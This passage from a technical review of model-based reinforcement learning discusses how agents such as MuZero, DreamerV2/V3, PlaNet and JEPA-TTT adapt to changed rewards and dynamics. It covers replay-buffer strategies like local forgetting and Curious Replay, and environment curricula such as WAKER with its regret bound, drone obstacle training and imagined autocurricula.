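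Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero in a version of Mountain Car, with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom of the valley, where the car had to come almost to rest. In its best setting, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for the model-free agent Sarsa(λ). MuZero adapted faster but still needed retraining in places where a good planner would have needed none. Raising the number of simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference.

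Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to how MuZero trains its value function. During each tree search, MuZero estimates the value of the current state and stores the estimate in its replay buffer. It later trains the value function towards targets built from these stored estimates. In phase 2, the estimates for states outside the zone all date from before the change, so replaying them trains the value function towards the old values again. An agent that updates only its current state has a similar problem.

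PlaNet could not learn this task at all, probably because it requires planning 80 to 120 steps ahead. Wan and colleagues therefore tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, where a simulated two-jointed arm must hold its tip on a target. They placed two targets in opposite corners, with an invisible one-way boundary around one of them, T1. The agents saw only images and earned a reward for every step the tip was on a target.

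Both agents learned the first task but failed to adapt in phase 2, whether Wan and colleagues kept all the data from both phases in the replay buffer or cleared the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The agents that kept all their data also did poorly in phase 3, where DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training.

With all the old data in the buffer, the models overestimated the reward at T1. With a cleared buffer, they predicted the reward at T1 correctly but were wrong about the rest of the space, including T2, because they had no data from there and had forgotten their earlier learning. Wan and colleagues add these two failure modes to those of the tabular planners. A large buffer mixes outdated data into training, while a small one lets a neural network forget places the agent hasn't visited lately.

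PlaNet uses its model to search for actions at every step and has no value function that could become outdated. Its failure therefore shows that an inaccurate model is enough to prevent adaptation, regardless of how the agent plans.

### Old data mislead, but deleting them causes forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Reacher test in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. At the end of phase 2, DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. A network would learn this value if half its records of T1 were old, since 2.5 is the average of the old reward, 4, and the new one, 1. T1 would then still look better than T2, which has a reward of 2. If a share p of the records is old, the average is 1 + 3p, so T1 looks worse than T2 only when p is less than a third.

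A smaller buffer discards old records sooner, but an ordinary buffer deletes the oldest transitions first, regardless of where they were collected. The false records of T1 and the accurate records of the route to T2 both date from phase 1, so the buffer deletes them together. Once it contains only transitions from the zone, the density ratio for a policy that goes to T2 is infinite on almost every step of the route.

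A test in an eight-by-eight grid shows that the range between these two problems can be narrow. With most ordinary buffers, the agent never adapted. With the two largest (900,000 and 1.8 million transitions), it came close to the best return early in phase 2 and then got worse again. For a short time, new records around T1 outnumbered old ones while the buffer still had enough records from elsewhere. The 1.8 million buffer stored every transition, so deletion cannot explain the agent's later decline in that case. Presumably the records from elsewhere had become too small a share of the training data.

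Wan and colleagues had avoided the dilemma in Mountain Car with a simpler, linear model, whose inputs divide the car's positions and speeds into overlapping tiles. Each prediction depends on only a few weights, so training near T1 hardly affects predictions elsewhere and the model needs no replay. The agent also started its planning updates from a large store of visited states. It came close to the best return in phase 2, even when half of its actions had random results. A version with neural networks failed at every buffer size tested.

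### A buffer that forgets locally

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural network and changed the rule for deletion. Their local-forgetting buffer, LoFo, treats each new transition as follows:

1. Find all the stored transitions that started in states close to the new one.
2. If their number has reached a fixed limit, delete the oldest of them.
3. Add the new transition.

In phase 2 of the LoCA test, new transitions near T1 replace old ones from the same area, and the records of T2 stay in the buffer. The buffer's contents also stay spread fairly evenly over the states, regardless of which states the current policy prefers.

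Two images of nearby states can look very different, so the agent needs a learned measure of closeness. It collects transitions with random actions at the beginning and trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state s, the state s′ that followed it and a set of other states u, the training loss is

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ‖f(s) − f(u)‖²)²

The left-hand term pulls together states that are one action apart. The other term pushes the remaining states away until their squared distances add up to β, a constant the designers choose. After this initial training, the network doesn't change.

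With LoFo, a deep version of Dyna-Q came close to the best return in phase 2 of both Mountain Car and the small grid, with far less data. In Mountain Car, the LoFo buffer held about 30,000 transitions at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In the grid, the LoFo buffer held about 25,600 transitions, or about 100 for each of the 256 distinct states.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, which complicates deletion because one sequence can contain both outdated and accurate steps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences but erased the reward from any step that LoFo would have deleted. The model could then keep learning from the data on the arm's movement, which was still accurate, without learning the old reward. With this change, both agents adapted in the Reacher test, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. It also adapted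 in a harder version where the targets moved to new positions in each episode.

These results show that a network can keep an accurate model of the whole environment after a local change, provided its data also stay accurate across the whole environment. The results depend on random actions being enough to explore each environment, on only the reward changing, and on the arm needing only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that a change in the dynamics would also alter which states are close to each other, so the agent would have to keep retraining its measure of closeness.

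LoFo also assumes that the world is unchanged wherever the agent has not revisited. That is reasonable when one reward falls, but a weakened motor affects the robot everywhere, so old records from places it has not revisited are also wrong. The newer agents discussed below, including DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, faced changes of this second kind, so their results don't show whether they would pass the LoCA test.

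### When a robot's motors weaken

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much old experience an agent should keep after an environment shift. Their main experiments used DreamerV3 to control Walker, a simulated body with two legs. From the same saved agent, they started several runs that differed only in the use of the replay buffer. The dynamics changed after 40,000 frames, and they averaged the returns over the next 90,000. They tested four conditions:

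- The actuators, the robot's motors, permanently lost half their gain, meaning that each command had half its former strength.
- One actuator permanently stopped working.
- The gain alternated between half and full strength every 20,000 frames.
- Nothing changed.

One version of the agent trained on its full history, in a buffer with room for a million transitions. Another trained only on the newest 10,000, or about 20 episodes. A third used a buffer modelled on World Models with Augmented Replay (WMAR), which preserves a diverse mix of past experience. The last used graded replay, which gives less weight to transitions that the current model predicts badly. The figures are mean returns over five runs:

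| Condition | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse mix | Graded replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of gain | 177 | 323 | 387 | 163 |
| One broken actuator | 232 | 404 | 418 | 246 |
| Alternating gain | 481 | 290 | 484 | 464 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 | 936 |

Keeping only the most recent 10,000 transitions clearly helped after a permanent change. When the old dynamics kept returning, it meant discarding data the agent would soon need again. It also lowered the score by about 200 points when nothing changed, so 10,000 transitions were evidently too few for learning to walk well.

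The diverse buffer had the highest average in all three conditions with a change, although it led the full history by only three points when the gain alternated. It seems a good choice when a designer can't predict the kind of change, but it lost 120 points when the dynamics stayed the same. On Cheetah, a simulated running body, it gained less than the recent data after actuator damage but lost less when the old dynamics returned.

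A smaller buffer alone does not explain the benefit of recent data. Yang and colleagues also tried a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history, and it did worse than the full history in both conditions they tested. In the same set of runs, the best approach to a permanent loss of gain was to clear the buffer once, at the moment of the change, and keep all later data. This gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for the newest 10,000 transitions and 220 for the full history. Clearing the buffer this way removes exactly the outdated data, but it requires knowing when the change happened and that it will last.

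Forgetting old data hurt more consistently than it helped. With TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, keeping only recent data lowered the return by 123 when the old dynamics recurred. After permanent damage, it raised the return by only 8, which is within the margin of error. TD-MPC2 with its full history still scored about 800 after the damage, so there was less to gain. Keeping only recent data appeared to help when ground friction fell gradually, but the result was too uncertain to confirm this.

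### Bias, variance and the size of the change

Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simpler problem, in which the agent estimates a single number by averaging its measurements. Old measurements introduce bias, an error in one direction, because they describe the earlier dynamics. But averaging fewer measurements increases variance, the part of the error that comes from chance. When the agent switches from all N measurements to the newest w, its expected squared error falls by

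ΔE = (ρ² − ρ_w²) × M² − σ² × (1/w − 1/N)

M is the size of the change, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement. ρ is the share of outdated measurements in the full buffer, and ρ_w is the share in the recent window. A positive result favours the recent window.

Suppose a joint's response to a command was 1.0 and is now 0.5, so M is 0.5. The agent has 1,000 measurements with a σ of 2, and only the newest 100 date from after the change. The full buffer is then 90% outdated, and a window of 100 contains nothing outdated:

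ΔE = (0.9² − 0²) × 0.5² − 2² × (1/100 − 1/1,000) = 0.2025 − 0.036 = 0.1665

The window reduces the expected squared error from 0.2065 to 0.04. If the response had dropped only to 0.9, M would be 0.1 and the reduction would be 0.0081 − 0.036, or about −0.028, so the old measurements would be worth keeping despite their bias. The expected error is the same with or without the window when M is about 0.21.

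If the response returns to 1.0 just after the agent has collected those 100 measurements, only 10% of the full buffer is outdated, but the whole window is. ΔE is then about −0.28, so the rule that helped before this change is now harmful, even though the buffer contains the same data.

Experiments with Walker followed this pattern. Recent data gave a worse return than the full history when the gain was 90%, 70% or 60% of its original value, but a better return at 50%. When Yang and colleagues kept the reduced gain at 50% and made the original dynamics return increasingly often, the advantage of recent data fell from 146 points to −287. The formula cannot predict these numbers because it leaves out the neural network and the effect of policy changes on the data collected.

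Outside a simulator, an agent would have to work out what kind of change it has encountered. Yang and colleagues estimated how each joint responded in each episode by comparing changes in its speed with the preceding commands. They used these estimates to measure the size of the change and how well a transition's age indicated whether it was outdated. Their simple rule was to recommend recent data if both numbers were high enough, and it gave the better option for 19 of 24 recorded runs.

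The method detected the permanent loss of half the gain within one episode in all five runs, but the rule made the right choice in only three of them. It also relied on complete recordings, which an agent does not have while it is operating.

### Replaying what the model predicts badly

An agent can also keep all its experience and change how often it trains on each part. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) tested this idea after finding that a curious agent could be slow to approach something new. They let a Plan2Explore agent explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then placed a magenta ball near the centre. The agent took ten times as long to interact with the ball as one that started with the ball in the arena.

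The agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but its world model still could not represent it properly because it trained on uniform samples from a buffer that held mostly experience from the empty arena. Although the agent had an intrinsic reward for seeking novelty, the poor model led it to choose badly where to go, so it collected little of the experience that would have improved the model.

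Curious Replay gives each stored transition i a priority, which sets how often the agent trains on it:

p_i = c × β^v_i + (|L_i| + ε)^α

Here v_i counts earlier replays of the transition, and L_i is the world model's error when the agent last trained on it. The other symbols are constants. Kauvar and colleagues set c to 10,000 and both β and α to 0.7. The count term is therefore 10,000 after the first replay, 7,000 after the second and about 280 after the eleventh. After 21 replays it is about 8, while an error of 100 contributes about 25. The agent therefore trains heavily on new experience at first, then mainly on transitions its model predicts badly.

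With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than without it. Kauvar and colleagues also restricted the movements of three simulated bodies and removed the restrictions after 500,000 steps. By step 750,000, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. In Crafter, the method raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4, while the MuZero agent that had explored for 150 million steps scored 16.4. Crafter's rules don't change, but an agent keeps reaching new situations as it makes better tools. Curious Replay trained more often on experience with recently discovered materials.

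Forgetting was not a problem in these tests. When the researchers removed the ball after another million steps, the model could still predict it in recorded episodes. On 20 standard tasks without any change, DreamerV3's performance hardly differed, but DreamerV2's fell from 716 to 644, with the largest losses in tasks where the agent has to swing up a pole or pendulum.

The size of a prediction error doesn't seem to show whether a transition is new, difficult or outdated. Curious Replay trains more on badly predicted transitions, which helps if they are new or difficult. Graded replay instead avoids them in case they are outdated, and in Yang and colleagues' tests it did about as well as using the full history.

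A changed reward could therefore cause Curious Replay to favor outdated experience. Once a model has learned that T1 pays 1, its prediction for an old record of T1 paying 4 has a large error, so the agent would replay that record more often. Kauvar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method for changing rewards like those in the LoCA test. The ball did not cause this problem because its arrival made little of the earlier experience false. Old images of the empty arena still showed correctly how the agent moved through it.

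### Updating a trained model during use

*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) starts with a trained model that is already in use. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a type of world model that encodes images as latent states and learns to predict the next latent state without reconstructing the image. In test-time training (TTT), the model keeps learning while the agent uses it.

Zhang and colleagues divided the model into an encoder that turns images into latent states, a predictor that estimates how actions change those states, and a reward network that scores them. They trained all three under the original dynamics, then changed the dynamics once and continued training only the predictor. After every few actions, the agent could compare the predicted latent state with the one it reached, so it needed no rewards to adapt.

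The agent plans as it acts, so a correction to the predictor can affect its next decision. It samples 256 action sequences, predicts their outcomes, and samples again around the best ones. After six rounds, it carries out the first five actions of the resulting plan, then plans again.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks with two changes each. In one task, for example, the agent pushes a block, and its commands suddenly took effect at a right angle to their former direction. In another, a robot arm carried out each command one step late and along the wrong axes. Scores run from 0 to 1. JEPA-TTT and the model-free agent each had 500 episodes to adapt to the new dynamics, and their average scores cover that whole period. The other two agents carry nothing over from one episode to the next, so each has the same figure in both columns:

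| Agent | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without updates | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| AdaJEPA | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Model-free agent with rewards | 0.307 | 0.279 |
| JEPA-TTT | 0.678 | 0.571 |

JEPA-TTT improved on the unchanged model in all eight cases, and its prediction error fell by 83% on average. The best scores slightly overstate its performance because they come from the best of ten evaluations, but its average score was also about twice that of any other agent.

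AdaJEPA also updates a JEPA model from new transitions, but it restores the original weights at the start of each episode. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same training method and number of updates. The best score was 0.729 when the predictor kept its updates between episodes and 0.289 when it did not. Most of these episodes lasted only 50 steps, apparently too few to learn new dynamics from scratch.

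They also compared ways of using the new data. Replaying stored transitions at random gave a best score of 0.678, barely above the 0.671 from using each one once in order. Extracting many overlapping sequences from each episode mattered more. An agent that used fewer sequences reached only 0.497, or 0.625 when it repeated them to match the number of updates.

In six of the eight cases, JEPA-TTT scored within 0.08 of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes of the new dynamics. The exceptions were the two changes to Reacher, where JEPA-TTT scored 0.76 and 0.69 and the model trained from scratch scored almost 1. When the dynamics did not change, 500 episodes of further training made little difference on average, though the score on Reacher dropped from 1.00 to 0.95.

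JEPA-TTT starts with an empty replay buffer at deployment, so it never trains on outdated transitions. This resembles clearing the buffer once when a permanent change occurs, which worked best for Walker. The experimenters have therefore already decided which data to discard. With a fixed encoder and reward network, the agent could not have passed the LoCA test, because nothing it observed would have lowered its estimate of T1.

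Zhang and colleagues did not return any of the robots to their original dynamics. The old predictor would work well there, but continued updates may have overwritten it, and the new buffer has no records from before the change. A designer could easily keep a copy of the old weights. The agent would then have to recognise when to switch back, and the changes that Yang and colleagues' detector sometimes missed were recurring ones.

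## Choosing which environments to explore

JEPA-TTT corrects a model after the dynamics have changed. If designers can guess what kind of change will come, they can also prepare the model beforehand by letting the agent explore many versions of the environment. A walking robot, for example, could practise on hundreds of simulated hillsides. Plan2Explore and similar methods determine what an agent does within an environment, but not which environment it enters next.

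The simplest method is domain randomisation, which draws each version of the environment at random from ranges the designer has chosen. This ignores how difficult each version is, although a model may need far more data to predict a robot's movements on rough ground than on flat ground. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduced WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), which sends the agent more often to the versions that its world model seems to predict worst. As in Plan2Explore, the agent explores without a task reward and learns its tasks afterwards in imagination.

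### Minimax regret

The regret of a given policy in an environment is the return of the best possible policy there minus the return of the given policy. The minimax regret objective selects the policy whose largest regret across environments is smallest.

Suppose the best possible return is 900 on flat ground and 400 on steep ground. Policy A earns 890 and 250, while policy B earns 790 and 340. A has the higher average return, 570 against 565. But A's largest regret is 150, on steep ground, and B's is 110, on flat ground, so B is the better policy under minimax regret.

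Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return would also favour B, but that rule fails if one of the terrains is impossible, because every policy then has the same worst return. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero for every policy on the impossible terrain, so the choice depends on the other terrains.

Unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, can pursue this objective through a teacher that picks environments and a student that learns in them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher values all environments equally. Other teachers pick environments based on the student's regret, and researchers also use them to discourage agents from learning the wrong goal. The same paper notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments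 because calculating it requires the best policy, so practical teachers use substitutes. The existing substitutes need a task reward, which WAKER's agent does not have while it explores.

### From model error to regret

Rigter and colleagues therefore looked for a link between regret and the world model's error, which doesn't depend on the task. They measure this error for each state and action as the total variation distance, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. If a move succeeds 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the distance is 0.1.

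The link depends on the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced with their exploration algorithm E³. Let V(π) be the return of a policy π in the real environment and V̂(π) its return in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the version that Rigter and colleagues prove is

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² × ε(π)

where ε(π) is the average model error over the states and actions that π visits in the model. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error can occur at any step, and the other because a single error can affect all the reward that follows. An error in a predicted reward affects only its own step. This explains why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers reward errors less serious than errors in the dynamics.

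Let π\* be the best policy for some task in the real environment, and π̂ the best one in the model. The agent will use π̂. The bound on its regret takes four steps:

1. By definition, the regret is V(π\*) − V(π̂).
2. Because π̂ is the best policy in the model, V̂(π̂) − V̂(π\*) is zero or more. Adding it to the regret gives an upper limit: regret ≤ [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].
3. Each bracket now compares the same policy in the model and the real environment, so the simulation lemma applies to both: regret ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² × [ε(π\*) + ε(π̂)].
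4. Both policies depend on a task that nobody has chosen yet. Let π_expl be the policy with the largest average model error of all. Neither ε(π\*) nor ε(π̂) can exceed ε(π_expl), so regret ≤ 4γ / (1 − γ)² × ε(π_expl).

The last line holds for every reward function and in each environment separately, so the largest ε(π_expl) across environments bounds the regret in all of them. To lower that bound, the agent has to improve its model where it is worst, using an exploration policy chosen to find errors.

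### How much the bound guarantees

With γ at 0.9, the factor 4γ / (1 − γ)² is 360, and the largest possible return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. An average model error of 0.001 therefore bounds the regret at 0.36, or 3.6% of the largest return. At an error of about 0.028, the bound reaches 10, which is uninformative because no policy's regret can exceed 10. With γ at 0.99, the factor is 39,600 and the largest return is 100, so the bound becomes uninformative at an error of about 0.0025.

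Part of this looseness is easy to remove. The proof uses an inequality that allows returns to be as far below zero as above it, but returns here are never negative. The usual form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024) restate in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, has a factor half as large, which would lower the limit from 0.36 to 0.18.

Lobel and Parr also found that the usual lemma overestimates how errors accumulate, because it can count more than the whole probability as misplaced. If the model predicts rewards exactly and its error is at most ε in every state, their bound is

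|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

For an error of 0.05 and a γ of 0.9, using this bound in step 3 limits the regret to 6.2. The usual lemma gives 9, and the version in the WAKER proof gives 18, which is more than the regret can be. The improvement almost disappears for small errors. For an error of 0.001, the limit is still about 0.18. The tighter bound can't directly replace the one in the WAKER proof, because it needs a limit on the error in every state, while WAKER's argument uses the average error over the states visited.

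Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter bound on a single policy's value is possible from the same information. In their example, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance, at each step, of entering a state with no reward and no exit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the objective used to train the model, such as a minimax objective, rather than from a sharper analysis.

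Most prediction errors do much less damage than the one in this example, but total variation distance does not measure how much damage an error does. In a deterministic environment, a model that predicts a block's position with certainty and is wrong by a millimetre has an error of 1, the largest possible, even if the mistake does not affect the task.

The derivation also assumes that the agent can find the best policy in its model for any reward, that the model's latent state retains everything relevant from past observations, and that the exploration policy finds the largest errors. In practice, the agent can't measure the true error. The bound is a good reason to seek out environments with high model error, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of the finished agent.

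### How WAKER picks an environment

WAKER keeps an error estimate for every version of the environment it has visited and repeats this cycle:

1. **Choose an environment.** With a probability of 20%, draw one by domain randomisation. Otherwise, choose among those already visited, favouring the ones with high error estimates.
2. **Explore.** Run the exploration policy there for one episode and store the data.
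3. **Train the world model**, a version of DreamerV2, on all the stored data.
4. **Imagine.** Start 15-step rollouts from stored states and follow the exploration policy in the model. Ten small networks predict each next latent state, and their average disagreement updates the error estimate for the environment that the starting state came from. The same rollouts train the exploration policy to seek disagreement.

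The random draws in step 1 ensure that the agent eventually visits the whole range. For the other draws, the main variant, WAKER-M, converts each estimate to z, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average, and picks each environment with probability proportional to e^z. An environment whose estimate is one standard deviation above the average is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be picked as one whose estimate is one standard deviation below.

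The other variant, WAKER-R, favours environments where the error estimate is falling fastest. In principle, this helps when an environment stays unpredictable however much data the agent collects, because its error estimate would stay high and WAKER-R would not favour it. The theory supports WAKER-M, because the bound depends on the size of the largest error.

Rigter and colleagues report that the WAKER-M variant began to favour steep, uneven ground after about 300,000 steps. The WAKER-R variant sampled all terrains about equally for the first 2 million steps, then moved to the difficult ones, apparently because the model had stopped improving on the easy ones.

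### Blocks and rough terrain

The tests used camera images in four simulated domains. In two of them, a walking or a hopping robot crosses terrain that varies in height and in the distance between its bumps. In Clean Up and Car Clean Up, a robot pushes coloured blocks to goal areas, and the arena's size and the number and colours of the blocks vary. The researchers trained each world model for six days, on 7.4 to 8.2 million steps, and then trained policies for 14 tasks without collecting more data.

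They could not calculate regret without knowing the best possible returns. Instead, they tested each policy in 100 randomly drawn environments and averaged the worst ten results. They also tested it outside the training range, on terrain with bumps 25% closer together, on stairs, and with one more block than the agent had ever seen. The table compares WAKER-M with domain randomisation (DR), using either Plan2Explore or random actions to explore. The scores for sorting blocks come from Clean Up and run from 0 to 1:

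| Task and test | Plan2Explore, WAKER-M | Plan2Explore, DR | Random actions, WAKER-M | Random actions, DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks, average | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Sort blocks, worst tenth | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Sort blocks, extra block | 0.499 | 0.289 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Walk, average | 909 | 900 | 386 | 387 |
| Walk, worst tenth | 818 | 749 | 244 | 224 |
| Walk, steeper terrain | 631 | 513 | 212 | 185 |
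| Hop, average | 484 | 492 | 36 | 46 |
| Hop, worst tenth | 342 | 279 | 9 | 10 |
| Hop, steeper terrain | 137 | 94 | 5 | 13 |

With Plan2Explore, WAKER-M had a better worst-case score than domain randomisation in 13 of the 14 tasks, and WAKER-R did in 12. The gains were largest in the tasks with blocks, probably because of how domain randomisation generates arenas. It first draws one of five arena sizes, numbered 0 to 4, and then a number of blocks from zero up to that size. Only 4% of its arenas therefore contain four blocks, and about 46% contain none, so the agent can learn nothing about pushing in nearly half its episodes.

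Empty arenas count as fully sorted, so they also inflate the average scores, which were 0.973 for WAKER-M and 0.929 for domain randomisation. If the test arenas had the same mix, agents trained with WAKER-M left about 5% of the work undone in arenas with blocks, and agents trained with domain randomisation left about 13%. This difference is larger than the difference between the average scores.

Rigter and colleagues conclude that the extra robustness does not reduce average performance. This is true overall, but WAKER-M had a slightly lower average than domain randomisation in all three hopping-robot tasks. The gap was largest for standing still, where WAKER-M scored 729 and domain randomisation scored 794. A plausible explanation is that WAKER-M collects more of its data on difficult terrain and less on ordinary terrain.

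The choice of environment could not make up for poor exploration within it. With random actions, the hopping robot learned almost nothing under any method, and the worst-case scores for sorting blocks in Clean Up stayed close to zero. In Car Clean Up, WAKER-M with random actions had a worst-case sorting score of 0.433, which was better than domain randomisation's 0.337 but less than half of WAKER-M's score with Plan2Explore.

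Practising only on the hardest environment was not enough either. An agent that always explored the largest arena with four blocks had a worst-case score of 0.041 for sorting in Car Clean Up, compared with 0.665 for domain randomisation and 0.894 for WAKER-M. Another baseline spent 80% of its time on environments that an expert had marked as difficult. It roughly matched WAKER-M on terrain but did much worse with blocks, probably because it trained on too few arenas with one or two blocks. A third baseline gradually widened the range of environments and did about as well as domain randomisation.

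Outside the training range, WAKER-M clearly outperformed domain randomisation with extra blocks and on steeper terrain. On stairs, its advantage was smaller for the walking robot (666 against 623 over five tasks) and absent for the hopping robot (398 against 404 over three tasks).

The method relies on error estimates that are comparable between environments. When the researchers trained one world model on both Clean Up and the walking robot, disagreement could have a different scale in each domain, so they had to normalise the estimates separately for each. WAKER-M still did better than domain randomisation. But a designer with many unrelated environments would need a way to tell whether a high estimate is due to a poor model or only to the larger scale of estimates in that environment.

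### Flying past obstacles

WAKER changes how often an agent visits each environment in a given set. A 2026 study of a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, changed the set itself. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, trained DreamerV3-style agents to reach a goal in a simulated room with five tall obstacles, using depth images and the drone's own position and motion. They compared four ways of placing the obstacles:

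- one fixed layout;
- five fixed layouts, including that one;
- new positions in every episode from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than chance would;
- new positions in every episode, drawn independently at random, so that obstacles can cluster and leave large gaps.

For each set, simple scripted controllers and random movements collected the data for a world model. Zanatta and colleagues then trained a policy in imagination and continued to update the model over a million real steps in the simulator. They tested every policy on all four sets and on an unseen layout with ten randomly placed obstacles, using 200 episodes per test. The figures are success rates:

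| Trained on | One layout | Five layouts | Evenly spread | Independent | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 99.5% | 89.5% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| Five layouts | 88.0% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Evenly spread | 97.0% | 96.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 72.0% |
| Independent | 91.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% |

The policy trained on a single layout was almost perfect there but crashed in about a quarter of episodes once the obstacles moved, so it had overfitted. Training on five layouts removed much of the overfitting when there were still five obstacles, but hardly helped when there were ten. Continuous variation helped in both cases.

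Training with evenly spread obstacles gave a 72% success rate on the unseen layout, compared with 67% for independently placed obstacles, the most random training set. Independent placement may waste some episodes on rooms where clustered obstacles leave an easy way through. But the gap is only ten flights out of 200, and chance alone would often produce that. There is much stronger evidence that continuous variation works better than a few fixed layouts.

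These success rates also don't measure the policies' regret. Ten obstacles may make some flights nearly impossible, and there is no policy trained on ten obstacles to compare against.

Zanatta and colleagues also trained a model-free agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on each of the four sets, using the same reward and navigation criteria. They give no success rates for PPO with ten obstacles, so the comparison does not show whether a world model helps a policy cope with an unfamiliar layout.

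They then flew the policies on a real drone without further training. All four policies succeeded in a space that resembled the simulation. In a corridor with a different shape and different obstacles, only the policy trained on a single layout failed. An earlier version of the paper reported nearly the opposite result in another corridor, which had seven panels as obstacles. The single-layout policy succeeded in all four flights there, while the policy trained on evenly spread obstacles circled until time ran out in all four. In these few flights, the corridor seems to have mattered as much as the training set.

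In another real flight, the drone repeatedly flew for five seconds at a time on the world model's predictions alone. It covered 76% of a 24.7-metre route this way. The predictions worsened during each period and recovered when the sensors came back on.

### Curricula inside a world model

WAKER needs a simulator that can produce whichever environment it selects. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson et al., 2025) studies an agent that has only recorded data. Its method, IMAC, trains a world model on a million transitions from 200 levels of a Procgen game and then freezes it. The policy trains entirely on rollouts imagined by the world model, and the curriculum selects the recorded state where each rollout starts and its number of steps.

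Half the time, IMAC draws a random starting state and a random length. Otherwise it returns to a start that scored high earlier. The score is high when rewards and later values exceed what the agent's value function predicted, which suggests the agent still has something to learn there. Across seven games, IMAC's average return on unseen levels was 4.99, compared with 4.03 when both the start and the length were always random. IMAC did better in every game, but each game had only three runs.

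Inside a frozen model, a score of this kind can be misleading, because an outcome can look surprisingly good either when the agent had underestimated a state or when the model wrongly predicts a reward. The agent cannot visit the real level to check which is the case, so the curriculum may keep returning to levels the model gets wrong. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the imagined levels depends on the diversity of the recorded data.

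The score is also closely related to positive value loss, a common substitute for regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites evidence that positive value loss is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from a level. It instead uses p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. This is 0.25 for a level the student solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. A curriculum based on this measure avoids impossible levels, but the measure requires a definition of success, so it could not guide WAKER's exploration before the task is known.

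*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) trains a teacher on a description of the student's current abilities, based on the student's behaviour in a set of evaluation environments. A generative model supplies synthetic training data for the teacher, so it needs fewer real interactions with the student.

Adaptive curricula also introduce distributional shift. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the teacher changes the mixture of environments while the student's policy changes which states it visits within each one. This could cause the same forgetting in a world model as in agents that stop visiting part of a grid. WAKER limits the risk by training on all its stored data and continuing to draw one environment in five at random.

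### Shifts that the designer leaves out

Every method here except IMAC starts from a set of environments that a designer has described with a few adjustable parameters. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the goal of environment design as an agent that generalises across all settings of those parameters. The WAKER bound likewise covers only the environments in the set. If the robot later meets a change that no parameter describes, the largest model error within the set does not bound its regret.

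Disagreement between networks may not reveal the gap either. In Clean Up, the size of the arena and the number and colours of the blocks vary, but the weight of the blocks does not. All ten networks can therefore learn the same rule about how far a push moves a block. Their predictions will then agree in every arena, so WAKER will treat pushing as already learned. If the robot later encounters a much heavier block, all ten networks may make the same wrong prediction, an overgeneralisation that no choice among the available arenas could have exposed.

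The tests outside the training range were mild by comparison, because most of them extended the range of something that had already varied in training. Even so, WAKER-M's average for walking fell by 31% on steeper terrain, and domain randomisation's fell by 43%. None of the tests weakened a motor, as the replay experiments with DreamerV3 did. The drone study varied the flight controller's settings during policy training but, according to the earlier version of the paper, did not test small objects or thin ones such as railings, which depth cameras detect poorly.

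The number of possible environments grows quickly as a designer adds parameters. With ten values each, three parameters give 1,000 environments and six give a million. Uniform sampling would visit most of them rarely or never, so a selective method should have a greater advantage in such a large set. However, WAKER stores a separate error estimate for each setting it has visited, and it would have no estimate for most of the million. Rigter and colleagues propose training a function to predict the error from the parameters, but that function would have to generalise to environments the agent has never entered.

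## When imagined experience makes a policy worse

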